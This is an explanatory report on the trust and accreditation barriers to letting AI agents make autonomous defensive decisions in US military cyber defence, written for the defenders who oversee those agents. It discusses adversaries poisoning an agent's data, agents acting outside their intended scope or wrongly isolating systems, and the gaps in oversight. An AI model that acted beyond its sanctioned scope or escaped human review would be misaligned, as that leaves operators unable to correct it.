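# Trust and accreditation barriers to autonomous AI decisions in military cyber defence

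## What military cyber defenders want AI to decide, and what holds them back

Military cyber defence protects an armed force's own computer networks from intruders and keeps them usable during an attack. Much of the work consists of small decisions. When a sensor flags odd behaviour on a computer, an analyst works out whether an attacker caused it, and someone then chooses whether to isolate the computer, block its traffic, disable an account or do nothing. A defensive cyber decision is a choice to act on one's own network against a suspected attack.

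Armed forces already use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort alerts and search logs. Some of their officials now want AI to make some of the decisions, because attackers also have AI and human analysts struggle to keep pace. So far, armed forces have not let AI decide alone at scale. In the United States, the best documented case, officials say the obstacle is that they do not yet know how to be confident that such a system would make acceptable decisions, or that an enemy had not taken control of it.

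### One network, many defenders

The US Department of Defense, which its officials now call the Department of War, has long called its main network the Department of Defense Information Network, or DODIN. According to *What is the DoDIN and Why is It So Special?* (2024), by JFHQ-DODIN, the headquarters that directs the network's defence, it comprises more than 15,000 networked and cloud environments, classified and unclassified, with 4 million computers and 145,000 mobile devices. Payroll, shops on military bases, aircraft refuelling and the operation of weapon systems all depend on it. Blocking the wrong computer could therefore cause anything from a nuisance to a military setback, depending on which part of the network it is in.

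Lieutenant General Paul Stanton leads the two organisations that share the central work of running and defending the US military's network. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) designs, builds and operates the network. The Cyber Defense Command (DCDC), until recently called Joint Force Headquarters-DODIN, directs its defence. DCDC has authority to order defensive action across 45 areas of the network, each with its own responsible commander or director. It is part of US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for operations in cyberspace.

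The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have a cyber command that supplies teams to Cyber Command. Cyber protection teams are the ones that defend military networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, told senators that these teams join local network defenders when necessary, and he also described investment in AI to improve detection and response times (*Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, 2026).

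Units called cybersecurity service providers do most of the everyday monitoring, and the department has 23 of them. DISA's analysts alone cover more than 2.4 million users and nearly 600 partner organisations, according to Gunn (2025), in *Disciplined analysis drives comprehensive cyber defense*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tried to count everyone involved in military cyber operations, including offensive ones. Its report *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) lists 434 organisations, with about 61,000 military and civilian staff and 9,500 contractors. In a structure of that size, the analyst who spots trouble on a server, the commander responsible for that part of the network and the unit that needs the server can easily be three different parties.

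GAO distinguishes routine network security work from defensive operations. Technicians fix known weaknesses and maintain equipment whether or not anyone is attacking. Defensive operations respond to an active or imminent threat, for example by closing the router ports an intruder is using to get in, or by blocking malicious software that is signalling to its owner outside the network. The dispute over AI is mostly about defensive operations, where the defender has to act on a suspicion.

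### From alert to recovery

The official procedure for handling a suspected attack has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Under the Department of Defense's *Cyber Incident Response* (2023), the instruction that governs this work, an incident goes through roughly these steps.

1. **Sensor and alert.** Monitoring tools, such as antivirus software and intrusion detection systems, record something unusual and raise an alert.
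2. **Analysis.** Responders identify the type of incident and the attacker's way in. They then rank its urgency by how much service the organisation has lost, how deep in the network the activity lies, what information is at risk and how long recovery would take.
3. **Choice.** They select a way to contain the incident. The criteria include the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the effect on the availability of services, the time and resources required, and whether the measure would contain the attack fully or only in part.
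4. **Action.** They carry out the containment, then remove the attacker's foothold by deleting malicious software or disabling accounts.
5. **Recovery.** They restore systems from clean backups or rebuild them, change passwords and confirm that everything works.

Real incidents do not always follow this order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyber Incident Handling Program* (2012) places "preliminary response actions" before the full analysis of an incident. Cyber defenders were acting on incomplete knowledge long before the use of AI.

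The third step is the hard one to hand to a machine, as the list of criteria shows. The choice depends partly on what a unit is using a server for and how badly it would miss that server over the next two hours. Logs and sensors can provide evidence of whether an intruder is present, but they are much poorer evidence of how the unit uses the server or how much it needs it. Stanton made this point in his written testimony in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Defense of the Department of Defense Information Network* (2025): "How a system is used determines how it must be defended."

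### Automation, autonomy and the loop

Automation means carrying out a response that people have written in advance as a fixed rule. The US military has used it for years. Federal News Network's *DISA wants to automate 75% of cyber activities*, a report on a 2024 press briefing, mentions tools that automatically block traffic where the military network meets the internet. Autonomy means choosing and carrying out a response without a person approving that particular action.

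Neither speed nor the use of AI makes a system autonomous rather than automated. A firewall rule can take effect in milliseconds with nobody watching, but it is still automation because a person decided beforehand what it would do. An AI model that ranks alerts for an analyst is not autonomous, however sophisticated it is. An AI agent, a newer possibility, is software that uses an AI model to choose and take a series of actions through other tools. It might search the logs, look up an account, compare the two and then instruct a firewall, without anyone having written that sequence beforehand.

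In a request to industry, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) described a shift from "passive automation" to systems that reason and act for human operators. DISA added that industry lacked mature standards for governing agents, and that without them the department risked deploying agents that acted outside their intended scope. AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association that runs the annual TechNet Cyber conference, printed the request in its *2026 TechNet Cyber Innovation Showcase* (2026).

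With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve an action before the system takes it. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse what it does. This is faster, but it protects against a mistake only if the person notices it in time and the action is reversible.

Officials do not always distinguish between having a human in the loop and having one on the loop. In AFCEA's *DISA & Cyber Defense Command Leverage AI Capabilities*, Stanton said he might let AI block a suspicious web address on the open internet, where the risk is very low and no military operation would suffer. Defenders could always lift the block later. The article presents this example with an assurance that humans remain in the loop. But if the AI imposes the block and a person only reviews it afterwards, the human is on the loop, and the AI has made a small decision autonomously.

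### What Hermann asked for in June 2026

Brian Hermann, DISA's program acquisition executive for cyber, has given the clearest public statement of what military cyber defenders want AI to decide and why they hesitate. He made the remarks, as reported by MeriTalk, on a panel at TechNet Cyber on 2 June 2026 and to reporters afterwards.

He said he had always favoured automating "75 to 80%" of what a defensive cyber operator does in a day. He expected the department to still need at least all its current staff, who would move to the "higher-end fight", meaning the difficult intrusions that routine methods miss.

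That percentage should be read with caution because it is an official's estimate and sources differ on what it covers. In 2026, Hermann applied it to an operator's whole daily work, while MeriTalk's summary applied it to the routine part. Two years earlier, Breaking Defense's *DISA eyes 'aggressive' goal of automating 75 percent of cyber capabilities* (2024) applied it to "administrative-like" capabilities. The figure also measures work rather than decisions. DISA could automate three quarters of an analyst's day by having software dismiss false alarms and gather evidence, without ever letting it isolate a server.

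The more important change since 2024 is in how much Hermann wants AI to decide. In 2024 he said DISA was "not close at all" to its goal, which was itself modest. As Federal News Network described it, new tools would combine the results of many sensors and suggest whether traffic was malicious, and an analyst would then only have to acknowledge the suggestion. By 2026 Hermann no longer thought that was enough. He argued that because adversaries were using AI, the department could not rely only on automation that needs a "man in the loop". He said it also needed sound AI tools that make defensive decisions "on-the-fly", learn from the department's own data, and adapt to new threats instead of following static rules.

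Stanton described the same pressure in his keynote that day. The most advanced AI models can quickly find and exploit weaknesses, and defenders must find a weakness, devise a fix and deploy it across the entire network before an attacker can exploit it. He said his own organisation could not do that alone, according to SIGNAL Media's *DISA Director Calls for Industry Partnerships as Frontier AI Reshapes Warfighting*.

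Yet Hermann also said the department was not ready to let AI make defensive decisions independently at scale. He named two conditions.

The first was confidence that these "could be accredited decisions". Accreditation is a responsible official's formal acceptance that a system may operate at a stated level of risk. The wording is slightly odd because the American version, the Authorization to Operate (ATO), covers an information system, whereas Hermann meant the system's decisions.

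His second condition was that adversaries had not hijacked the system. He singled out poisoning, which means corrupting the data an AI system learns from or relies on so that it makes wrong decisions. An agent might perform very well against every attack its testers thought of and still fail this condition if an enemy had spent months shaping its data.

The rest of Hermann's plan adds to that worry. DISA is combining security and operational data previously stored separately around the agency. Hermann expected the work to finish by the end of 2026, called it the foundation for future AI-enabled operations and warned against a patchwork of disconnected AI tools. He has good reason to want this, since an agent with only a fraction of the evidence will misjudge what it finds. But an adversary gains more by corrupting a body of data when more of the defence depends on it.

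Hermann described a gradual approach. AI would first propose response rules, and people would review and approve each one. As operators grew comfortable, some of those rules would take effect "right out of the gate". He conceded that the result would probably not be perfect and that the department would have to learn how to get there.

In the first stage, the AI drafts and a person decides, so the result is still close to ordinary automation. The second stage removes the person's approval, which may matter more than it seems because a rule applies to every later event that fits it. Unlike a single action approved in error, a bad rule that nobody has reviewed will repeat its mistake across the network until someone notices.

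Other senior officials set different limits on what AI may decide. MeriTalk's *DAF Cyber Adviser* quotes Wanda Jones-Heath, principal cyber adviser to the Department of the Air Force, as saying in October 2026 that AI can present information but "the human must always make a decision". Taken literally, that rules out what Hermann wants. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer, was less absolute. He said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that the command was testing varying levels of oversight but would never release a "human-out-of-the-loop tool", which leaves room for a human on the loop. Army Cyber Command is building a workforce of AI agents, but in October it still kept a human in the loop for all of their work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

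Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as a human decision. Suppose a commander approves a class of minor, reversible responses in advance, and software later applies one on its own. Hermann's second stage is much easier to accept for someone who considers that a human decision, but the question gets harder as the consequences grow. On 2 December 2026 Alex Hornberger, a technical director in DISA's cyber acquisition office, argued that the military could no longer "people our way out of problems" and should automate routine operations. At the same event Chris Cardran, an adviser at the security software company Splunk, wanted to keep a human in the loop because automated responses "could actually cause some damage" (MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats* covers both talks).

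### A server that air planners need

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent monitors a server that supports air operations planning. Shortly after midnight, an administrator's account logs in from a workstation it has never used and starts copying the file that holds other users' login credentials. This activity suggests that someone has stolen the administrator's credentials and is collecting more, but it is also consistent with the administrator coming in to repair the planning software before morning, using the nearest workstation and starting with a backup.

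The agent could isolate the server by cutting its connections to the rest of the network. That would stop any intruder from using the server to reach other machines, but it would also stop the planners from working. The agent could instead block the unfamiliar workstation or revoke the administrator's certificate, the digital pass that admits a user to the network. Stanton told senators in 2025 that his organisations can revoke certificates "on the spot". These narrower measures would let the planners keep working, but they may fail if the intruder already has a second account. Alternatively, the agent could alert the duty analyst and wait.

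Official guidance supports both fast action and caution. The Department of Defense's incident instruction has a separate category for the theft of core credentials, such as those of administrators who control a whole group of systems, because a thief who holds them can go almost anywhere. The same instruction tells responders to consider service availability when they choose how to contain an attack. Stanton told senators in March 2026 that defenders must protect the critical systems on which commanders depend, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations* (2026). For this server, that is a reason both to act fast against an intruder and to avoid switching it off by mistake. DISA's chief information officer, Roger Greenwell, has said that national security missions cannot tolerate outages, according to ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence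 Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* (2026), and that concern applies equally to outages caused by defenders.

What happens to the server depends on the arrangement. A fixed rule that isolates any server on which an unfamiliar workstation copies credentials will isolate this one, regardless of what the planners are doing. With a human in the loop, the agent recommends isolation, and the copying continues until the analyst responds. With a human on the loop, the agent isolates the server immediately and the analyst can reconnect it, but the planners lose the time in between. In the later stage of Hermann's path, the agent might immediately write a new rule and apply it to every similar server in the network, including some it has no reason to suspect.

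## The cost of acting wrongly and the cost of acting late

The agent guarding the air planners' server has to choose before anyone knows whether an intruder is using the administrator's account. Better detection would help, but someone would still have to weigh the harm of cutting the planners off needlessly against the harm of leaving an intruder active until an analyst responds. Comparing the two takes only simple arithmetic, which shows why a detector that catches nine attacks in ten can still be a poor reason to isolate anything automatically.

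### When acting without a person pays

Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, given what the agent has seen. Let *D* be the harm of disrupting legitimate work, here the planning time lost until someone reconnects the server. Let *H* be the extra damage an intruder would do between the alert and the analyst's decision, which acting immediately would prevent. *D* and *H* need a common unit, such as money, hours of lost work or a commander's rough score.

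If the agent isolates the server at once, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *D*. If it waits, the intruder is real with probability *p*, so the expected cost of waiting is *p* × *H*. Acting is better when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

which rearranges to

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*).

When delay and disruption are equally harmful, the agent should act if an attack is more likely than not. When delay is nine times as harmful, a 10 per cent chance of an attack is enough.

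*D* counts only when there is no attack because the derivation assumes that an analyst who confirmed a real one would isolate the server anyway, so the planners would lose it either way. That assumption can fail in wartime, when a commander in the middle of an operation may prefer a compromised server to no server. *D* then counts whether or not the intruder is real, and the agent should act only if *p* × *H* is greater than *D*. If *D* exceeds *H*, the agent should not isolate the server even if it is certain of an attack.

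Suppose the evidence from the server (a strange workstation and a copied credentials file) puts *p* at 40 per cent. The invented scores below show how much the answer depends on what the planners are doing.

| Situation and action | *D* | *H* | Act if *p* is above | At *p* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime: isolate the server | 1 | 9 | 10% | Isolate |
| Operation at dawn: isolate the server | 30 | 10 | 75% | Wait |
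| Operation, and an intruder could alter the plan: isolate the server | 30 | 30 | 50% | Wait |
| Operation: block only the strange workstation | 1 | 6 | 14% | Block |

In peacetime the planners might be drafting next month's exercise and could manage without the server until morning. If aircraft are due to take off on a plan that is still on the server, the same outage does far more harm. An intruder is also more dangerous then, so the third row has a higher *H* and a lower threshold than the second. Blocking the workstation prevents less damage, but it disrupts so little that it is worth doing on modest evidence.

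The detector's output is identical in all four rows. The answer changes mainly with *D*, and security logs contain little evidence about *D*. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has made a similar point about civilian organisations. He considers automated defence more a problem of organisational politics than of technology, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. The NCSC has outlined a framework for estimating the risk of a defensive action, and the least risky actions are often those that advise a person without changing the system.

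Chismon also wants research into how to prove that an action thought to be low-risk really is. AI might analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route by which its users connect, or examine a program to establish every network call it could make. Either result would put an upper limit on *D*. If the analysis showed that no legitimate user took a certain route, an agent could close it with little risk.

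The analyst's speed affects the harm from both acting wrongly and acting late. If someone responds within two minutes, an intruder gains little from the delay, and a server isolated by mistake soon comes back online. If nobody responds until morning, both harms grow, and the threshold depends on which grows faster.

### Ten attacks in a million events

It is harder to estimate *p* than a good detection rate would suggest, because attacks are rare. As an illustration, imagine a network whose sensors record a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and suppose that ten of them are malicious. The detector flags 90 per cent of the malicious events. It also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, which is its false positive rate. On an average day it produces:

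- 10 × 0.9 = 9 true alerts
- 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000 false alerts

Any given alert therefore has a 9 in 1,009 chance of being real, or about 0.9 per cent. This is the base-rate problem, in which the detector classifies 99.9 per cent of harmless events correctly but more than 99 per cent of its alerts are still false because there are so many harmless events.

Software that isolated a computer at every alert would wrongly cut off about 1,000 machines a day to stop nine attacks. That would be worthwhile only if *H* were more than 111 times *D*. Some actions may meet that test, such as Stanton's example of blocking an obscure web address on the open internet, which has almost no consequences when it is a mistake. Isolating the planners' server falls far short of the test.

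Automatic isolation is worthwhile when the day's nine true alerts prevent more harm than the false ones cause. With the peacetime scores, the limit is 81 false alerts a day, so the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.1 per cent to about 0.008 per cent. If *D* and *H* are equal, the limit is nine false alerts a day, or 0.0009 per cent. If *D* is three times *H*, as in the dawn operation, the limit is three a day, or 0.0003 per cent, which is more than 300 times lower than the rate in the example.

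Detecting every attack would produce ten true alerts instead of nine, raising *p* only from 0.9 to 1 per cent. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its value would raise *p* to about 8 per cent. A network of 4 million computers records far more than a million events a day, so the tolerable false positive rate is even lower unless attacks increase in proportion.

An agent could improve the odds before acting by investigating each alert further, for example by checking whether the administrator had a repair scheduled that night. Suppose this second check confirms 90 per cent of real attacks and mistakenly confirms only 1 per cent of false alarms. About eight true alerts and ten false ones would remain, and *p* would rise to 45 per cent. That is enough to justify isolating a server in peacetime, but not during the operation. However, this calculation assumes that the two checks make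 mistakes independently, which may not be true. An administrator doing an unscheduled midnight repair would look suspicious on both checks.

A decoy, such as a false password file that no legitimate user has reason to open, should produce very few false alarms, so an alert from it is much stronger evidence of an attack than an odd login. The NCSC recommends such decoys against AI-driven attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. They seem to work particularly well on AI. The security company Horizon3 found that 21 AI models fell for decoys 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for human hackers, as The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* reported. Horizon3's chief executive conceded that a capable attacker may still recognise a decoy.

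### What the Army has published about Panoptic Junction

Panoptic Junction, the US Army's AI monitoring tool, is one of the few military systems of this kind with a public performance figure. One set of AI functions uses threat intelligence and the records the department keeps when it authorises a system to identify the most important risks in a particular part of the network. A second set uses those priorities to search event logs for anomalies and malicious activity.

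The Army finished a prototype of its AI cyber monitoring tool in 2024. Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, then head of Army Cyber Command, said that any attacks it missed were either unsuccessful or "behaviors that could be categorized as benign". A 12-month pilot followed. DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot* lists "false positive reduction" among the pilot's aims, so false alarms were evidently a concern. *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), the Army's own account, put the prototype's success rate in detecting malicious activity at 87 per cent. In October 2026 Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the rate was roughly 90 per cent, according to The Vanguard USA.

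None of these accounts gives a false positive rate, and without one the figure is nearly useless for deciding whether to let software act. In the illustrative network, with a 90 per cent detection rate, an alert is almost certainly wrong if the false positive rate is 0.1 per cent, but about 99 per cent likely to be right if it is one in ten million.

The Army has not explained what it counted, either. An intrusion can involve dozens of steps, and a tool that flags one of them might count as having caught the attack or as having missed most of it. Barrett's remark adds to the uncertainty. If some of the "missed" activity was benign, it should not have counted as missed, and the true detection rate was higher than 87 per cent. But a defender would still want to know about an attack that failed. The change from 87 per cent in 2025 to "roughly" 90 per cent in 2026 does not establish that the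 tool improved, since the tests may have differed.

These gaps are tolerable in an analyst's assistant, because a false alert only wastes some of the analyst's time before it is discarded. The gaps matter much more for Project Griffin, the Army's pilot of AI agents that would respond to attacks as well as detect them. Pugh said the project is meant to act on threats so that an operator doesn't have to get to a keyboard instantly. According to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026), the Army's request to companies requires the system to distinguish real threats from false positives and to let administrators set the confidence thresholds at which it may act. The request drew 108 submissions, and the Army planned to award two contracts in October 2026.

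### How much faster attacks have become

The case for accepting some of these false alarms is that delay has become more dangerous. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley commands the 16th Air Force, which defends the Air Force's networks. In August 2026 he said that AI agents now do in "minutes and seconds" the reconnaissance and attack development that once took months or years, Guzman reported in *16th Air Force Advances Cyber Defenses*. In July the NCSC had made the milder claim that AI-aided adversaries can cut reconnaissance and the discovery of weaknesses from weeks to minutes, according to The Record.

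Both statements are mostly about what attackers do before they get in. Faster preparation means more attacks and less time to repair a weakness, but *H* depends on how much damage an intruder does between the alert and the analyst's decision. The most relevant evidence on that comes from Microsoft, which reported in October 2026 that, with AI, hackers need minutes instead of days to steal data, find login details and move deeper into a network. If that is typical, an analyst who takes half an hour to reach the planners' server may get there after the intruder has moved on to other machines.

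Tests by Ensign InfoSecurity, a Singapore security company, provide contrary evidence about the same stage. All ten frontier AI models it tested broke into its test system, but at least half then struggled to steal login details and move between systems consistently. A human attacker who uses AI for the steps it does well could still be very fast, and newer models may not share the weakness.

Attacks have also become more frequent, although the evidence for this is recent. In September software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) covered a speech on 3 November in which the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents.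 At that point experts still had not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of weaknesses discovered. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

Attackers were running cheap agent software, originally built for testing defences, with open AI models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC found these tools faster, more exhaustive and more persistent than human attackers without them. But the agency also said that the tools exploited no new kinds of weakness and were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It cautioned that future tools might be stealthier.

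These observations cover organisations in many sectors, so they are imperfect evidence about military networks. A foreign intelligence service trying to read an air plan would presumably be quieter than a criminal with a free tool. The rise in volume still matters to a military defender because it lengthens the queue. At ten minutes each, the 1,009 alerts in the illustrative network would take 168 hours to examine, or 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If attackers doubled the number of alerts and the staff stayed the same, analysts would take longer to reach the genuine intrusion on the planners' server, however slowly that intruder moved.

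### The Army's April 2026 exercise

On 27 April 2026, the US Army held a half-day exercise based on this fear at the Pentagon, with 14 senior executives from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation, helped design and moderate it. In the scenario, set in a future Indo-Pacific crisis, an adversary used AI to launch continuous, adapting attacks on Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes the task as identifying existing AI tools that could help and policy gaps that might prevent the Army from adopting them.

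Participants discussed which defensive processes the Army could eventually automate fully, and how to lure and manipulate an adversary's AI agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, Barrett's successor at Army Cyber Command, concluded that AI had to do more than assist analysts. "It's not just about augmenting the human," he told reporters, as quoted in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*. If it were, he said, the Army would be further behind than it believed. He also said developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived.

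The exercise is good evidence of what Army leaders worry about but weak evidence that people are too slow. The scenario assumed they were, and many of the companies in the room sell products meant to solve that problem. Eubank said, however, that none of the 19 items he took away for improvement was a specific product. The event also had consequences, as Project Griffin belongs to the same Army programme as these exercises, and Pugh similarly described its premise as how to respond to thousands of autonomous attacks at once.

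### Outages that defensive tools caused

Defensive software has itself done damage quickly. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, which runs deep inside the Windows operating system and watches for attacks. The update was meant to help Falcon recognise a new kind of malicious behaviour, but it relied on 21 inputs where the software supplied 20, and computers that received it crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices went down. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment.

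CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not fix the computers that had already crashed. Many kept crashing before they could receive a correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. An AI agent's mistake could be similarly hard to undo. If it cuts a server off from the network, it may also cut the connection someone would use to send the command to reconnect.

An older failure is closer to a wrong defensive decision than the Falcon crashes, which involved neither an AI decision nor a false detection of an attack. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software misidentified a core component of Windows XP as a virus. The software automatically quarantined the file, as it was designed to do with viruses, and affected computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. The same false positive triggered the same response on every machine that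 met the same conditions.

Both cases expose a weakness in the simple decision rule, which treats each isolation as a separate risk. Air planners who lose one server can perhaps move to another. If an agent wrongly isolates every planning server at once, they have nowhere to go, and the total harm is much greater than the harm of one outage multiplied by the number of servers. *D* therefore rises with the number of machines an agent can affect at once, and the required certainty should rise with it. The Army says its new command-and-control platform can quickly isolate suspicious software before it spreads, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). It is much safer to automate stopping a program on one machine than stopping it everywhere.

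### Whether to move faster or wait

Those who want to move faster can argue that waiting is also a decision, and that the harm it does is easier to overlook. An outage caused by a defender's tool is easily traced to that tool, but when an intruder spreads for an hour because nobody had reached the alert, people blame the intruder rather than the delay. Officials may therefore give too much weight to *D*. If the intruder needs five minutes and the analyst needs twenty, human approval arrives after most of the damage is done. Pugh made a version of this argument in October, when he said the Army could not shy away from the technology "because of potential fears" while its adversaries used it, according to MeriTalk. The argument does not depend on trusting AI in general, and it is strong for narrow, reversible actions such as blocking a workstation, where even a mediocre detector may do more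 good than harm.

Those who favour waiting can argue that nobody has published the figures needed to show that broader actions would do more good than harm. Public figures for the best documented Army tool omit false positives, the harm of an outage depends on facts that security software rarely has, and an attacker who knows how the system responds might trigger false alarms on purpose. They can also cite guidance on AI agents from the NCSC and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which warns that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Information Security Buzz reported that the NCSC advises organisations to start with low-risk uses and to put resilience and reversibility before efficiency until standards and security tools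 improve.

Defenders can also reduce *H* without giving software more authority. Alex Hornberger of DISA recommends dividing networks into small segments and restricting administrators' privileges so that an intruder can do less, according to MeriTalk. Army Cyber Command has added AI to Gabriel Nimbus, the platform that holds its defensive data, so that soldiers spend less time searching for a threat and more time deciding how to stop it. In the U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon*, one officer said that it "empowers one analyst to act as many". If so, an analyst would reach the planners' server sooner, and there would be less to gain from letting software act alone. But segmenting a network as old and varied as the US military's takes years, and a quicker analyst may still be too slow for an attack that takes minutes. The NCSC expects AI agents to eventually become the best defence against such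 attacks.

Much of the disagreement is about what a person adds during the delay. An analyst who telephones the planners and learns that the administrator is in the next room reduces *p* from 40 per cent to almost nothing in a few minutes. If the analyst instead looks at the same logs as the agent and clicks "approve", the delay only gives the intruder more time. Army Cyber Command's operators already check its agents' work every day, so the command could count how often they overrule an agent and how often they are right to do so.

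## What official authorisation approves, and what it leaves out

A US authorizing official approves an information system, meaning a set of hardware, software, accounts and connections, and accepts the cybersecurity risk that remains after testing. The approval largely does not cover whether an agent in that system should make a particular decision, such as cutting off the air planners at midnight. So even if Army Cyber Command counted every time its operators overruled the agent, the counts would play only a small part in the approval. The existing process does not provide the "accredited decisions" that Hermann asked for.

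### Seven steps to an authorisation

The process is the Risk Management Framework (RMF). The Pentagon adapted it from a framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies in general. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) requires every military system to have a valid authorisation before it begins operating. The table applies the RMF's seven steps to the agent that guards the planners' server.

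| Step | What happens | What it could mean for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The organisation assigns roles and sets its tolerance for risk. The authorizing official fixes the system's boundary. | The official decides whether the planning server is inside the agent's system or outside it. |
| Categorise | The owner rates the harm that would follow a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. | The owner considers what an enemy could do by reading the agent's data, altering its instructions or shutting it down. |
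| Select | The owner chooses security controls, such as access limits and logging. The authorizing official approves the plan. | The agent gets permission to change firewall rules but not to read the planners' files. |
| Implement | The owner puts the controls in place and records any departure from the plan. | Engineers install the agent, its account and its logs. |
| Assess | An assessor tests whether the controls work as intended. | The assessor checks that nobody else can use the agent's account. |
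| Authorise | The authorizing official accepts or rejects the remaining risk. | The official signs for the agent's system as a whole. |
| Monitor | The owner and assessor keep checking the controls and report changes. | They look for new weaknesses and altered settings. |

The assessor must be suitably independent. By default, the assessor is the chief information security officer of the armed service or agency concerned, who may delegate the role. The assessor's report goes into a package with the security plan and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the remaining faults and how the owner will fix them. The authorizing official adds the decision document and then tracks the repairs.

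A system can go into use with known faults. The authorizing official can grant a full Authorization to Operate (ATO), grant one with conditions, allow testing only, or refuse. If the remaining risk is high or very high, the organisation's chief information officer must first record agreement or disagreement. The official must work for the government, cannot delegate the decision, and can withdraw the authorisation at any time. When some risk remains, the official must tell the system's operators how it might affect them.

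What the official's signature covers depends on how risk is defined. The instruction defines cybersecurity risk as the probability of loss or harm from a cyberattack or breach. If the agent mistakes an administrator for an intruder and isolates the server, the outage falls outside that definition because no attack or breach occurred. The authorisation step is broader, because the official must judge whether the risk to military operations is acceptable. A careful official could use that wording to ask about mistaken isolations. But assessors mainly test whether the controls protect the system, and an agent could pass all those tests and still make poor decisions.

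### Why the model needs no ATO of its own

The department had begun adapting the RMF to AI by 2024. David McKeown, then its chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that his team's first set of AI controls was "a little bit more vague" than usual, but a start. He also said that many of the concerns about AI had nothing to do with cybersecurity and needed a higher-level framework.

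The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), whose second version came out that July, is much more detailed. It divides an AI system into the model and an infrastructure layer, which is the hardware or cloud service that hosts the model, together with its security monitoring. The infrastructure layer needs an ATO. The model, which the guide treats as an algorithm and its data, does not need one and instead goes through a shorter procedure called "Assess Only", which the RMF already uses for hardware and software components. Cybersecurity staff collect evidence about the model's origin, training, software components, security scans and test results. They add this evidence to the infrastructure's package, and the authorizing official decides on the combined package.

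This arrangement makes sense for security because one server might host several models whose owners replace them every few weeks, and the same access limits and logs would protect them all. Under the guide, adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation. The cybersecurity team must still check that the model brings no unacceptable cybersecurity risk. The guide calls for a new authorisation decision if the model changes the system's risk, and the authorizing official can also insist on one.

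The guide also covers threats that a checklist for ordinary servers would miss. It recommends controls against training data poisoning, tests under realistic hostile conditions, and monitoring for departures from the behaviour the model learned in training. But military organisations may choose how to apply the guide, and each sets its own tolerance for risk. According to the guide, there is also no single answer to how much cybersecurity evidence is enough. Two authorizing officials could therefore follow the guide and still reach opposite decisions about the same model from the same evidence.

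The guide sets no expectations for performance. It leaves them to the Responsible AI Toolkit, published by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, and to each organisation's own plans for using AI. Authorizing officials are "not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions about risk. An official could therefore read in the package that the agent raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless events and still properly authorise it, because the guide sets no false-alarm rate above which the official must refuse.

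### Who approves the quality of the decisions

A military system can therefore have a valid authorisation without anyone having approved the quality of its decisions. Someone will usually have tested them, since the guide calls for rigorous tests that the model performs "within accepted parameters". But the testers only report the results, and the authorizing official, who accepts the cybersecurity risk, is not responsible for those results. The commander who needs the planning server may not have seen the test results or the risk decision.

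An announcement by MixMode (2026), a company that sells AI for cyber defence, illustrates the difference. Its software continually learns what normal activity on a network looks like and flags whatever does not fit. In August 2026 the company said it had received an ATO from a US intelligence agency and a Certificate to Field from the Department of War. It says the certificate confirms an evaluation against the department's standards for software security and risk. The company also calls its detection "highly accurate", but does not say the certificate confirms this.

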